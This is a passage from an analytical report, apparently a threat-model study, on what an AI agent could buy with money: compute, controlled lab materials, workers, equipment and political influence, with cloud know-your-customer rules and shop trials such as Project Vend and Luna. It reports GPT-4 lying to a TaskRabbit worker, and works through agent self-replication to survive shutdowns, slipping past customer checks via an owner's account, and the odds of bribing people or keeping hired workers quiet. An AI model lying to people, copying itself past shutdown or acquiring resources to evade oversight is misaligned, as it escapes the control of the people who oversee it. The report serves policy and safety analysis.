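Export restrictions can also apply to a company because of who owns it. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes an American rule that applies the restrictions of certain blacklists to any company at least half owned by firms on them. The government suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as part of trade talks with China. A company selling its shares can also limit the control that buyers gain. When Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 per cent of ASML in 2012 to help pay for its research, they accepted tight limits on their voting rights.

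An AI can't own shares, so a person or company would have to be the buyer. The reviews would focus on that buyer's owners and officers and might well overlook the software advising them. But owning a licensed laboratory does not entitle anyone to its contents. The vetted staff still control access and answer to inspectors, and any strange instructions from a new owner would go to people with a legal duty to report problems.

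### A test for an assessor

For anything an AI might try to buy, an assessor can ask whether offering twice as much would help, and then whether waiting a year would. If neither would, someone hasn't consented or the law bars the AI from buying it at all.

| Good | Main limit | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A B300 server in the US, for a company with a known owner | Price | Money |
| The same server in China | Price, some delay and legal risk | Money, until enforcement tightens |
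| A large grid connection in Texas | Time | Waiting, or building a power plant |
| An ASML machine | Consent of the seller and a government | A long record as a chipmaker |
| Astra's full cyber features | Consent of the seller | OpenAI's trust |
| Anthrax for research | Consent of regulators and vetted staff | Nothing, for software applying by itself |
| Smallpox virus | Absolute bar | A new international agreement |

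Whether money is enough to buy something depends on the buyer as well as the good. An American company and a Chinese one face different limits on buying the same server, and an AI acting without a legal person behind it is completely barred from buying many things that its owner could order in an afternoon.

Consent needs the most care, because money can influence it. Suppose that a purchase needs *k* people to agree to something they should refuse, and that each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all agree is

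q^k

If each person an AI approaches has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to help, the chance that five people all agree is 1 in 100,000. If a large bribe raises each person's chance to 50 per cent, the chance that all five agree is still only about 3 per cent, and anyone who refuses may call the police. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which isn't true of people who share a loyalty, as the members of Aum Shinrikyo did. Even so, an AI that needs one dealer to cooperate is in a far better position than one that needs several people in a laboratory to cooperate.

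## Buying computing power

Very few people need to agree to sell an AI system computing power. A cloud company delivers it over the internet, often within minutes and without an employee reviewing the order. The AI can use it to do paid work, run experiments or train a model. It can also run more copies of itself if it has its own *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. The developers of most leading models keep theirs secret, so an agent built on one of those models can normally pay to run more copies of itself only through the developer.

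### Four ways to buy

The cheapest way to start is to pay per use for somebody else's model. A richer buyer could rent *accelerators* (chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do the arithmetic for AI models) by the hour, or reserve thousands of them for years. With billions of dollars, it could have its own data centre built.

| Route | Price | Smallest commitment | Checks on the customer | Wait | What the seller can do later |
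|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying per use for a model | About $5 per million tokens | A few dollars | Usually an email address and a means of payment | Minutes | Block the account at once |
| Renting by the hour | $2.95 for an H100, $10.85 for a B300 | An hour on one chip or one server | Much the same, with more questions about large orders | Minutes, if any are free | Switch off the machines at once |
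| Reserving a cluster | $2.35 an hour for an H100 (March 2026) | Usually six months to five years, partly prepaid | Contract talks and a look at the customer's finances | Often months | Switch it off, but perhaps owe damages |
| Building a data centre | $25,000–35,000 for each H100 card, plus everything around it | Millions of dollars | Chip seller, landlord, power company and any lenders | Often years | Refuse repairs, but not take back the chips |

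Developers charge for their models by the *token*, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word (unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens). The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that its own average cost is about $5 per million tokens. At that price, $1 million would buy 200 billion tokens. Some services that sell access to models accept cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues. But customers get only the abilities that the developer chooses to sell, and the developer can refuse further requests.

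According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill from two members of Congress would require the largest developers to be able to block suspicious accounts, restrict users and reduce the computing power a model gets. It would cover only companies that operate a very expensive model and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so companies that only rent out chips would be exempt.

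Someone who rents accelerators can choose which model to run. The hourly prices in the table are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind them. Prices for the same chip vary a lot. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a *neocloud* (a company that specialises in renting out accelerators), raised its list price to $4.50 on 1 October. Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97, paid in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A new customer with no bargaining power will probably pay closer to the advertised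 prices.

The November index puts the H200 at $6.88, more than twice the price of the H100, although the two chips calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory. Nebius charges only 20 per cent more for the H200. Buyers may be paying the larger premium because memory is scarce, but the index's H200 figure rose by nearly 15 per cent in one week and may depend on a small number of deals.

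A customer's reputation matters as much as its money when it reserves a cluster. SemiAnalysis explains that neoclouds borrow against their long contracts, so their lenders care who has promised to pay. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract and passes the computing power on to an AI developer, because lenders trust the larger company. An AI with no credit history might offer to pay in full in advance. It would then have to trust the provider with the whole sum, and only the AI's owner could sue if the provider switched the cluster off.

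An H100 card costs as much as roughly 12 to 16 months of rent at $2.95 an hour, using the purchase price in the table from Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a rental company's blog post. But the buyer also needs servers, a building, cooling and electricity. According to SemiAnalysis, 50 megawatts can support about 24,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. At the American prices quoted for similar B300 servers, that many chips would cost between $1.5 billion and $3.6 billion. Builders commonly estimate more than $10 million a megawatt for the site itself, which would add more than $500 million. A buyer can sometimes avoid the long wait for a grid connection. xAI says it got its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines.

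### What a sum rents

A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of accelerators that a sum rents for a year is

sum / (8,760 × hourly price)

At $2.50 an hour, a round figure between the spring contract price and the autumn prices, an H100 costs $21,900 a year.

| Hourly price | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.50 (H100, round figure) | 46 | 4,570 | 457,000 |
| $2.95 (H100, November index) | 39 | 3,870 | 387,000 |
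| $4.50 (H100, Nebius list price) | 25 | 2,540 | 254,000 |
| $10.85 (B300, November index) | 11 | 1,050 | 105,000 |

The same amount of money has been buying less computing power over time. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article based on figures from the firm Silicon Data, puts the rental price of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026. A million dollars would then have rented about 57 of them for a year, compared with 39 in late November, though the two figures are based on prices from different sources. Prices for newer chips have risen faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing increases since January of 160 per cent for the H200 and 120 per cent for the B200, compared with 35 per cent for the H100.

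An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model whose weights fill a terabyte needs at least 13 of them. $1 million would pay for 46 H100s for a year, enough to run three copies of the model, each of which can work on many requests at once. But it is far too little to train a leading model.

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to a ranking by Epoch AI. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, a site of that size could run about 454,000 GB300s. At $2.50 an hour, $10 billion would rent almost the same number of H100s for a year, but H100s are less than half as fast as GB300s. The $100 million budget would rent about 1 per cent as many.

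Even $10 billion is small next to what the industry spends. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about $10 billion every five days. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so $10 billion would rent roughly 2 per cent of it.

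### Where the list price runs out

But most of those 22 million are not for rent, and in early 2026 the list price stopped being available even for small orders. Renting 64 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs about $1.4 million a year. When SemiAnalysis looked for that many H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

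Rental companies tend to keep their hourly prices fixed for long periods and change them only when too many or too few of their chips are in use. In a shortage, they therefore sell out before they raise prices, and even customers willing to pay more can't rent chips. Where prices float, they can go very high. SemiAnalysis reports customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 chip. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it benefits when buyers worry about supply. But prices have kept rising since its report, which suggests that the shortage was real and continues.

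Renting more chips for less time would not help much. At $2.50 an hour, a million dollars would pay for about 550 H100s for a month, but most spending on rentals goes to contracts of at least six months, and 550 chips are much harder to find than the 46 that the same money would rent for a year.

A buyer with $100 million would have to negotiate. In the spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A buyer with $10 billion would be competing with AI developers that reserve 50 or 100 megawatts at a time for four or five years. Renting 457,000 chips would take nine or ten of the 100-megawatt deals. An order that large would also push up the price, so the last column of the table, which uses today's prices, probably overstates what anyone could rent for $10 billion.

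### Know-your-customer rules for the cloud

Banks have to identify their customers, but American cloud companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to ask customers about themselves. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require checks on anyone who rents computing power above a threshold, which the government would set in total arithmetic operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into operations without reading a customer's data or code.

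Providers would then have to collect information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim argue that such a scheme can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

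A footnote discusses AI agents as customers, using the hypothetical case of a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. It recommends ensuring that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an agent that is not acting through a person or company, but not one that uses its owner's account or manages a properly registered company.

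The reporting threshold leaves a larger gap. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting foreign customers who train large models. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 1.2 × 10²² operations in a year, so reaching the threshold in a year would take about 8,000 H100s and cost about $207 million at $2.95 an hour for each chip. A customer who spent $10 million would use less than 5 per cent of the threshold's operations. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller customers, but also many ordinary companies and researchers, which Egan and Heim want to avoid.

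They also leave out *inference*, the computing used to run a model after training. An AI could run a thousand copies of an existing model without a training run. The scheme also depends on other countries adopting similar rules and on providers sharing information about customers, for which they would need guidance on competition law.

### The American rule and the bills since

The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Providers with good enough security programmes could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

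Companies had told the bureau that providers normally required an email address and a payment method before opening an account, but collected no standard set of details. Some doubted that identity checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to avoid them. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would have done little about an agent with an American owner.

The proposal stalled. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for reports on training runs, but the identity checks rest on an order from the end of Trump's first term. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

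Later efforts have concentrated on China. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control cloud access to chips, but it has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as letting cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, which is much weaker than requiring them to identify customers. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push to add stricter export controls to the year-end defence bill.

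The department meanwhile acted without a new statute. Its rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Renting about 760 H100s, the rule's threshold, would cost a Chinese company around $20 million a year at $2.95 per chip per hour.

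This rule does include a know-your-customer duty. National Law Review explains that chip exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes being aware that it is highly probable, so an exporter can't safely avoid asking about use.

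The duty may not last. The department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives the department authority for everything in the rule. Even if the rule survives, it does not restrict renting by American-owned companies.

### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent that starts with little money has to earn what it spends on computing. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

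E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue an agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs include running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They don't give the agent's costs, but they also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that can reportedly run for about $1 an hour. If the agent had used such a model around the clock, it would have paid $168 and had about $32 left for other costs. If it had needed its own H100 at $2.95 an hour, it would have lost about $296.

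One proposed scale has four levels of independence for AI agents. A level 1 agent depends on a human sponsor for its money and accounts. A level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or an account tied to someone's identity. A level 3 agent copies itself fast enough to survive shutdowns. A level 4 agent can also test and install changes to its own code and strategy, which would help it keep earning after a website banned it or a profitable niche disappeared.

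Reaching level 3 depends on the surplus. Suppose each new copy needs a month's running costs in advance, which is $730 at $1 an hour. An agent that saves $32 a week could afford a copy about every 23 weeks. If hosts shut down the average copy after ten weeks, the agents would die out. With a surplus of $320 a week, an agent could start a copy in a little over two weeks, and the number of agents would grow.

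The evidence that agents can earn such a surplus is thin, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects in fields such as animation, game development and architectural design. As of October 2025, the best agent had completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so agents would probably do better now. Finishing a job also doesn't guarantee a profit, and Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend. Four of the six models in Nof1's trading contest lost money even before counting the cost of running them.

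Yet an agent that already has money may not need to break even. At $1 an hour, $1 million would keep one running for 114 years. The need to break even is therefore a serious obstacle for an agent that starts with no money or keeps spending its balance on more copies. For an agent with a generous owner or a large balance, the host's willingness to keep serving it matters more.

Copies of an AI system could keep their own earnings, share one wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. If copies shared a wallet, the developer could empty it to stop them from spreading.

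### Whether anyone could block the purchases

In forum discussions among people who study AI risk, some think it would be hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from buying computing power. They also expect an operation to become easier to detect and shut down as it grows. Others reply that AI chips are scattered around the world, that many sellers do little to check their buyers, and that some countries would have looser rules than others. They doubt that governments could stop all small purchases, but concede that governments could probably limit such agents to a small share of the world's AI chips.

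The two sides are closer than they seem, because much of their disagreement is about small orders. Providers' normal checks would not stop an order for 46 H100s, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not stop one for 4,570. At present, a shortage of chips may be a bigger obstacle to the larger order than any law. The larger order would also require a negotiated contract, and the provider would want to know who would pay for the rest of the term.

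Controls on payment would also have missed the incidents of 2026, such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents gained access to other people's systems without paying. If an agent does pay, a provider that becomes suspicious can switch off its rented machines within minutes. But such agents are hard to notice, because a paying customer who runs an AI model around the clock looks like most of a neocloud's other customers.

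## Hiring people and ordering equipment

A cloud company can rent out a server without any of its staff speaking to the customer, but workers and equipment makers usually deal with an employer or buyer for weeks or years, so they have more chances to notice something odd. Several companies have let AI agents hire staff and buy goods with real money. In the best-documented trials, a company had agreed to take responsibility for the agent's actions.

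### Shops with an AI in charge

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office in a trial called Project Vend. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. The agent's task was to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

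The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, retailers delivered the goods and Andon Labs handled the stock. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, such as Dutch specialities, but much worse at selling goods profitably. Anthropic's staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost. Claudius lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

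The second phase used newer models, gave the agent customer-record software, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks became rarer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent still ran into legal problems and customers still manipulated it. For instance, it offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a separate trial, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a vending-machine agent to give away its whole stock.

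Suppliers were willing to sell to Claudius, but it then lost money to people who simply asked for a better deal. An AI buyer this easy to persuade would get less for its money than list prices suggest, even if no bank or seller questioned it.

### Luna and her staff

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna, on 1 April 2026. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, hired contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants. Andon Labs helped with permits and signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month. The company still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their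 pay.

Recruiting went fairly well, though one of the first two hires was wary because of AI scams. Andon Labs also signed the lease for an AI-run café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

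Managing people was harder. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a channel all staff could read. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Andon Labs has had to step in several times over employment law.

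One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to LobsterBlog, Luna had first proposed only a formal warning and changed its answer after a manager made the desired outcome clear. Headlines about an AI firing a human therefore overstate how much Luna did alone. The reports disagree about whether Luna had already warned the worker.

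The shop has also lost money, probably more than the published balance suggests. After about five months the account held $61,186, according to LobsterBlog. (Entrepreneur reported that Luna was "down $62,000", but seems to have confused the loss with what was left.) etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at around $20,000, so about $59,000 must have left the account. Rent for five months was $37,500. The remaining $21,500 is too little to pay two full-time workers in San Francisco for that long and stock a shop, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills separately. Andon Labs also had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 to run Luna.

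Some of these failures may not last. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in other tests, so the leniency may be specific to the model. But the journalist Evan Ratliff, who had AI agents run his start-up, told Scientific American that they too had a lot of trouble supervising a human intern and getting her to do the work they wanted.

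### Many workers and few jobs

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone comes from a 2023 safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The test showed that GPT-4 would lie to a worker to finish a task, but not that it could hire somebody unaided, because the researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it.

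RentAHuman, a website launched on 1 February 2026, was built for AI agents to hire people. Agents can post jobs and pay workers through a software interface, and the site holds the money until the hirer approves proof of the work. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that more than 81,000 workers signed up in the first days, but only about 80 agents were active.

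Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications and offered 12,049 places, since one listing can seek hundreds of people. Workers had filled 295 of those places, or 2.4 per cent. The site showed 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no place filled, which suggests that the people who posted them had closed them without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent in the proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

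*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a repeat check on 31 May that found 980 listings on RentAHuman. Two rival sites, Human Pages and GoHireHumans, had one listing between them.

| Date in 2026 | Registered workers | Work on offer |
|---|---:|---|
| Early February | 81,000 | About 80 active agents |
| 20 February | 539,000 (a few days earlier) | 303 listings, 37 marked completed |
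| 31 May | Not recorded | 981 listings across three sites, 531 of them already cancelled |
| 3 December | 787,000 | No published count of completed or paid tasks |

Most of the customers may not be agents either. In May, only 72 of 779 genuine task listings had a label naming an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. But the labels are unreliable. In February, about a third of the listings arrived through channels meant for software, and the site labelled nearly all of them as human. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns against generalising from early measurements of RentAHuman until researchers have repeated them on other sites and over a longer period.

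Individual reports are no more encouraging. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. When he applied for jobs, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Landes found in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 parcel pickup had attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done. *RentAHuman*, the company's own profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, now also advertises an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies.

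This suggests that willing workers outnumber paying customers. An AI with money would therefore have many applicants to choose from. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 a worker, and at that price $10,000 would pay for 400 errands.

Some of those errands would fail, and the AI would have to find out which. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent of listings required a photograph as proof and 31 per cent required some proof of identity. Suppose a project needs ten errands, and each worker has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. All ten errands would succeed only 11 per cent of the time. If the AI paid twice as much to send two people on every errand, and needed only one of them to succeed, each errand would succeed 96 per cent of the time and the whole project 66 per cent of the time. Money can buy reliability when tasks are small, separate and easy to repeat. It helps less with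 a roof repair, where a second crew may have to undo the first crew's work.

### What pay does not secure

An employer can't write everything it wants into a contract, so it depends on workers doing more than the minimum when nobody is watching. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that firms get this partly by paying more than workers could earn elsewhere, so that workers have something to lose. If a job pays $3,000 a month more than the alternative and should last two years, a worker who gets fired at the start loses $72,000. An AI could offer the same premium, but the worker may doubt that the job will last, since the AI's owner could close its account next week. If the worker expects the job to last only two months, the premium is worth $6,000.

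Secrecy is harder to buy, because a worker who has already been paid can still talk. This matters only to an AI that has something to hide. David Grimes, a physicist, estimated in 2016 from three exposed scandals that each person who knows a secret has about a 4-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given year. At that rate, the chance that any of 20 people would leak a secret within a year is about 1 in 12,500. His cases involved institutions such as the US National Security Agency, whose staff had careers and often convictions at stake. Strangers who took a job from a website would probably talk far more readily. If each had a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance of a leak from 20 people would be 18 per cent.

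Specialists with scarce skills often care who they work for. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each, and several accepted but others declined. A very high salary therefore attracts some of the best people, but an employer who needs one particular person may not be able to hire them at any salary. An AI employer might put off some specialists and attract others who are curious about working for one.

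### Errands and careers

An AI could pay people to run a hundred errands without any of them learning much about the AI. Skilled employment lasts longer and involves far more paperwork. In the United States, the employer must examine documents that show a new employee's identity and right to work, normally within three working days of the start date, and a person must sign the form that records this check. The employer also needs a taxpayer number and must withhold tax from each paycheck.

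| | A $25 errand | An engineer at $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker asks about | The task and when payment comes | The employer, its plans and its finances |
| Contract | The website's terms | A signed agreement with a legal person |
| Tax | The payer usually reports nothing below $2,000 a year | Withholding and payroll tax from the first pay day |
| Identity checks | Whatever the website requires | The employer checks the worker, and the worker looks up the employer |
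| What the worker learns | One step | Much of the project |

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that even an errand needs a legal party behind the agent requesting it. Few workers will ask who that party is before accepting a $25 errand, but an engineer leaving another job for this one will, and the answer has to remain convincing for as long as the job lasts.

$10 million would employ 50 engineers for a year if each cost $200,000, including payroll tax, insurance and equipment. Finding 50 good engineers usually takes many months, and an unknown company would have to pay more or accept weaker candidates. An AI could handle most of the recruitment, much as Luna did, for a company with a human owner and an office. Without such a company, the AI could probably get only freelancers, who would each see part of the work.

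### Ordering a microscope and a milling machine

Buying large equipment, such as a *scanning electron microscope* or a *five-axis machining centre*, also takes months and involves several people on each side. The microscope uses a beam of electrons to show details far too small for an ordinary microscope. The machining centre cuts complicated metal parts by moving the tool and the workpiece in five directions. Makers rarely publish prices or delivery times, so the figures here are rough.

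| Stage | Scanning electron microscope | Five-axis machining centre |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 to $1 million | $200,000 to more than $1 million |
| Quotation | The seller asks what samples the buyer will study | The seller asks for drawings of the parts |
| Credit check | Company records and references | The same, or a finance company's own checks |
| Delivery address | A room with little vibration or magnetic interference | A workshop with a strong floor and industrial power |
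| Lead time | 3 to 6 months | 4 to 12 months |
| Installation | About a week, plus training | Specialist movers, then a week or two of setting up |
| Service | About 10 per cent of the price each year | Repairs, parts and software |

An AI could handle the quotation stage well. It would have to explain by email or phone what the machine is for and choose between options, and it may know more about microscopes than the typical customer. The seller would then want to know which company was buying. A business with ten years of accounts might get 30 days to pay, but a new one would usually have to pay a deposit of about a third with the order and most of the rest before delivery. The new buyer would therefore bear the risk that the seller delivers late or goes bankrupt.

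An AI that can afford specialised equipment still needs a suitable building to put it in. A microscope maker will often survey the room first, and may not guarantee the machine's performance if a lift or tram line is too close. A machining centre can weigh more than 10 tonnes, so the landlord has to agree to it. The AI also needs at least one reliable employee on site to let the engineers in, learn to use the machine and sign to confirm that it works.

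The maker keeps some power over the machine after the sale. Both machines need parts and expert repairs, which the maker can refuse to provide. Some manufacturers, including DMG Mori, also fit machine tools with a sensor that locks a moved machine until the company approves its new location, largely because many five-axis machines need an export licence. Used machines are cheaper and can arrive within weeks, but often come without installation or a warranty.

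An agent that buys for an established laboratory or factory can use the accounts, building and staff already there, but an AI that starts with only money would have to arrange them first. If the AI bought a $400,000 microscope, it might easily spend another $200,000 in the first year on rent, an operator and a service contract.

### Why sellers ask questions before they refuse

A seller who notices something strange about an order has to judge how likely it is that the order is illicit. The answer depends on how common illicit orders are to begin with. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is illicit, and a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of illicit orders and 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million orders, 100 are illicit, and 90 of those show the sign. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 honest orders. The chance that a flagged order is illicit is therefore

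90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged customers are honest, so a seller who refused them all would lose a great deal of business. If a sale brings $40,000 of profit, refusing a flagged order is worthwhile only when an illicit sale would cost the seller more than about 111 times that, or $4.4 million. Asking the customer a question takes a few minutes. If 95 per cent of honest customers can answer it well and only 20 per cent of illicit ones can, the chance that a customer who fails to answer is illicit rises to about 13 per cent.

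Publicity about rogue agents can change sellers' starting estimate of how common illicit orders are. After the attack on Hugging Face in July and the news of Arizona's investigation in November, a seller may assume a higher rate among customers who seem to be AI agents, even if the true rate has not changed.

| Assumed share of orders that are illicit | Chance that a flagged order is illicit | Loss above which refusing pays |
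|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | $4.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | $444,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | $44,000 |

A seller who assumes the highest of these rates would refuse many orders that another seller, seeing the same warning sign, would accept after a phone call. These refusals would hinder an honest agent as much as a dangerous one.

People are also more likely to refuse when they lose little by refusing. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent's code was rejected by a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a piece of software. Maintainers often earn nothing by accepting a stranger's code, so a slight doubt can be enough for them to refuse, while an equipment seller who refused would give up $40,000.

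Some suppliers already seem to ignore AI customers. *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days into its job, mentions vendors who stopped replying. They may have stopped because they distrusted an AI, but suppliers also ignore small shops with human owners.

Many of the warning signs sellers look for would also fit an AI with innocent aims. The US Commerce Department advises exporters to be careful with customers who offer cash for expensive goods that people normally buy on credit, or who decline routine installation and training. An AI with a large balance, no credit history and no staff might well do both.

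As more ordinary companies let agents do their purchasing, sellers will learn less from the fact that an agent placed an order. If agents place 90 per cent of illicit orders and 30 per cent of honest ones, and 1 order in 10,000 is illicit, an order from an agent has only a 0.03 per cent chance of being illicit. A seller would learn more by asking for the name of the person who will be there when the machine arrives.

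## Buying political and public influence

American law requires many buyers of political influence to identify themselves publicly, whereas an equipment seller asks for a buyer's identity privately. How much they must disclose depends on whether the money goes to an election campaign, a lobbyist, an advertisement or voting shares.

### Who may pay for an election campaign

A US citizen or permanent resident could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026. Companies may not give to federal candidates. But since two court decisions in 2010, companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to *super PACs*, committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. Non-profit groups that spend some of their money on politics usually don't have to name their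 donors publicly.

Foreign governments, foreign companies and foreigners without permanent residence may not spend money to influence the election of any American candidate or take part in an American company's decisions about election spending. Another law forbids making contributions in someone else's name or knowingly letting one's own name be used for them. Ryan Salame, an executive of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to make illegal contributions. Prosecutors counted more than 300 illegal contributions by FTX executives, worth tens of millions of dollars.

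Neither ban mentions AI as a source of money, nor do the federal rules on lobbying and large shareholdings. Election law defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another organisation or group of people, so if an AI system sends its owner's money to a super PAC, the law would normally treat the owner as the donor. When a company has one human owner and isn't taxed as a corporation, the Federal Election Commission attributes the company's contributions to that owner. That rule would cover many of the AI-managed companies that Delaware has proposed. The election rules that do mention AI mostly concern the content of messages, such as faked recordings of candidates.

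A foreigner may not choose which candidates an American company supports, but no equivalent rule stops an AI manager from making that choice. The public record would show the company's name and the amount it gave.

### What campaign spending achieves

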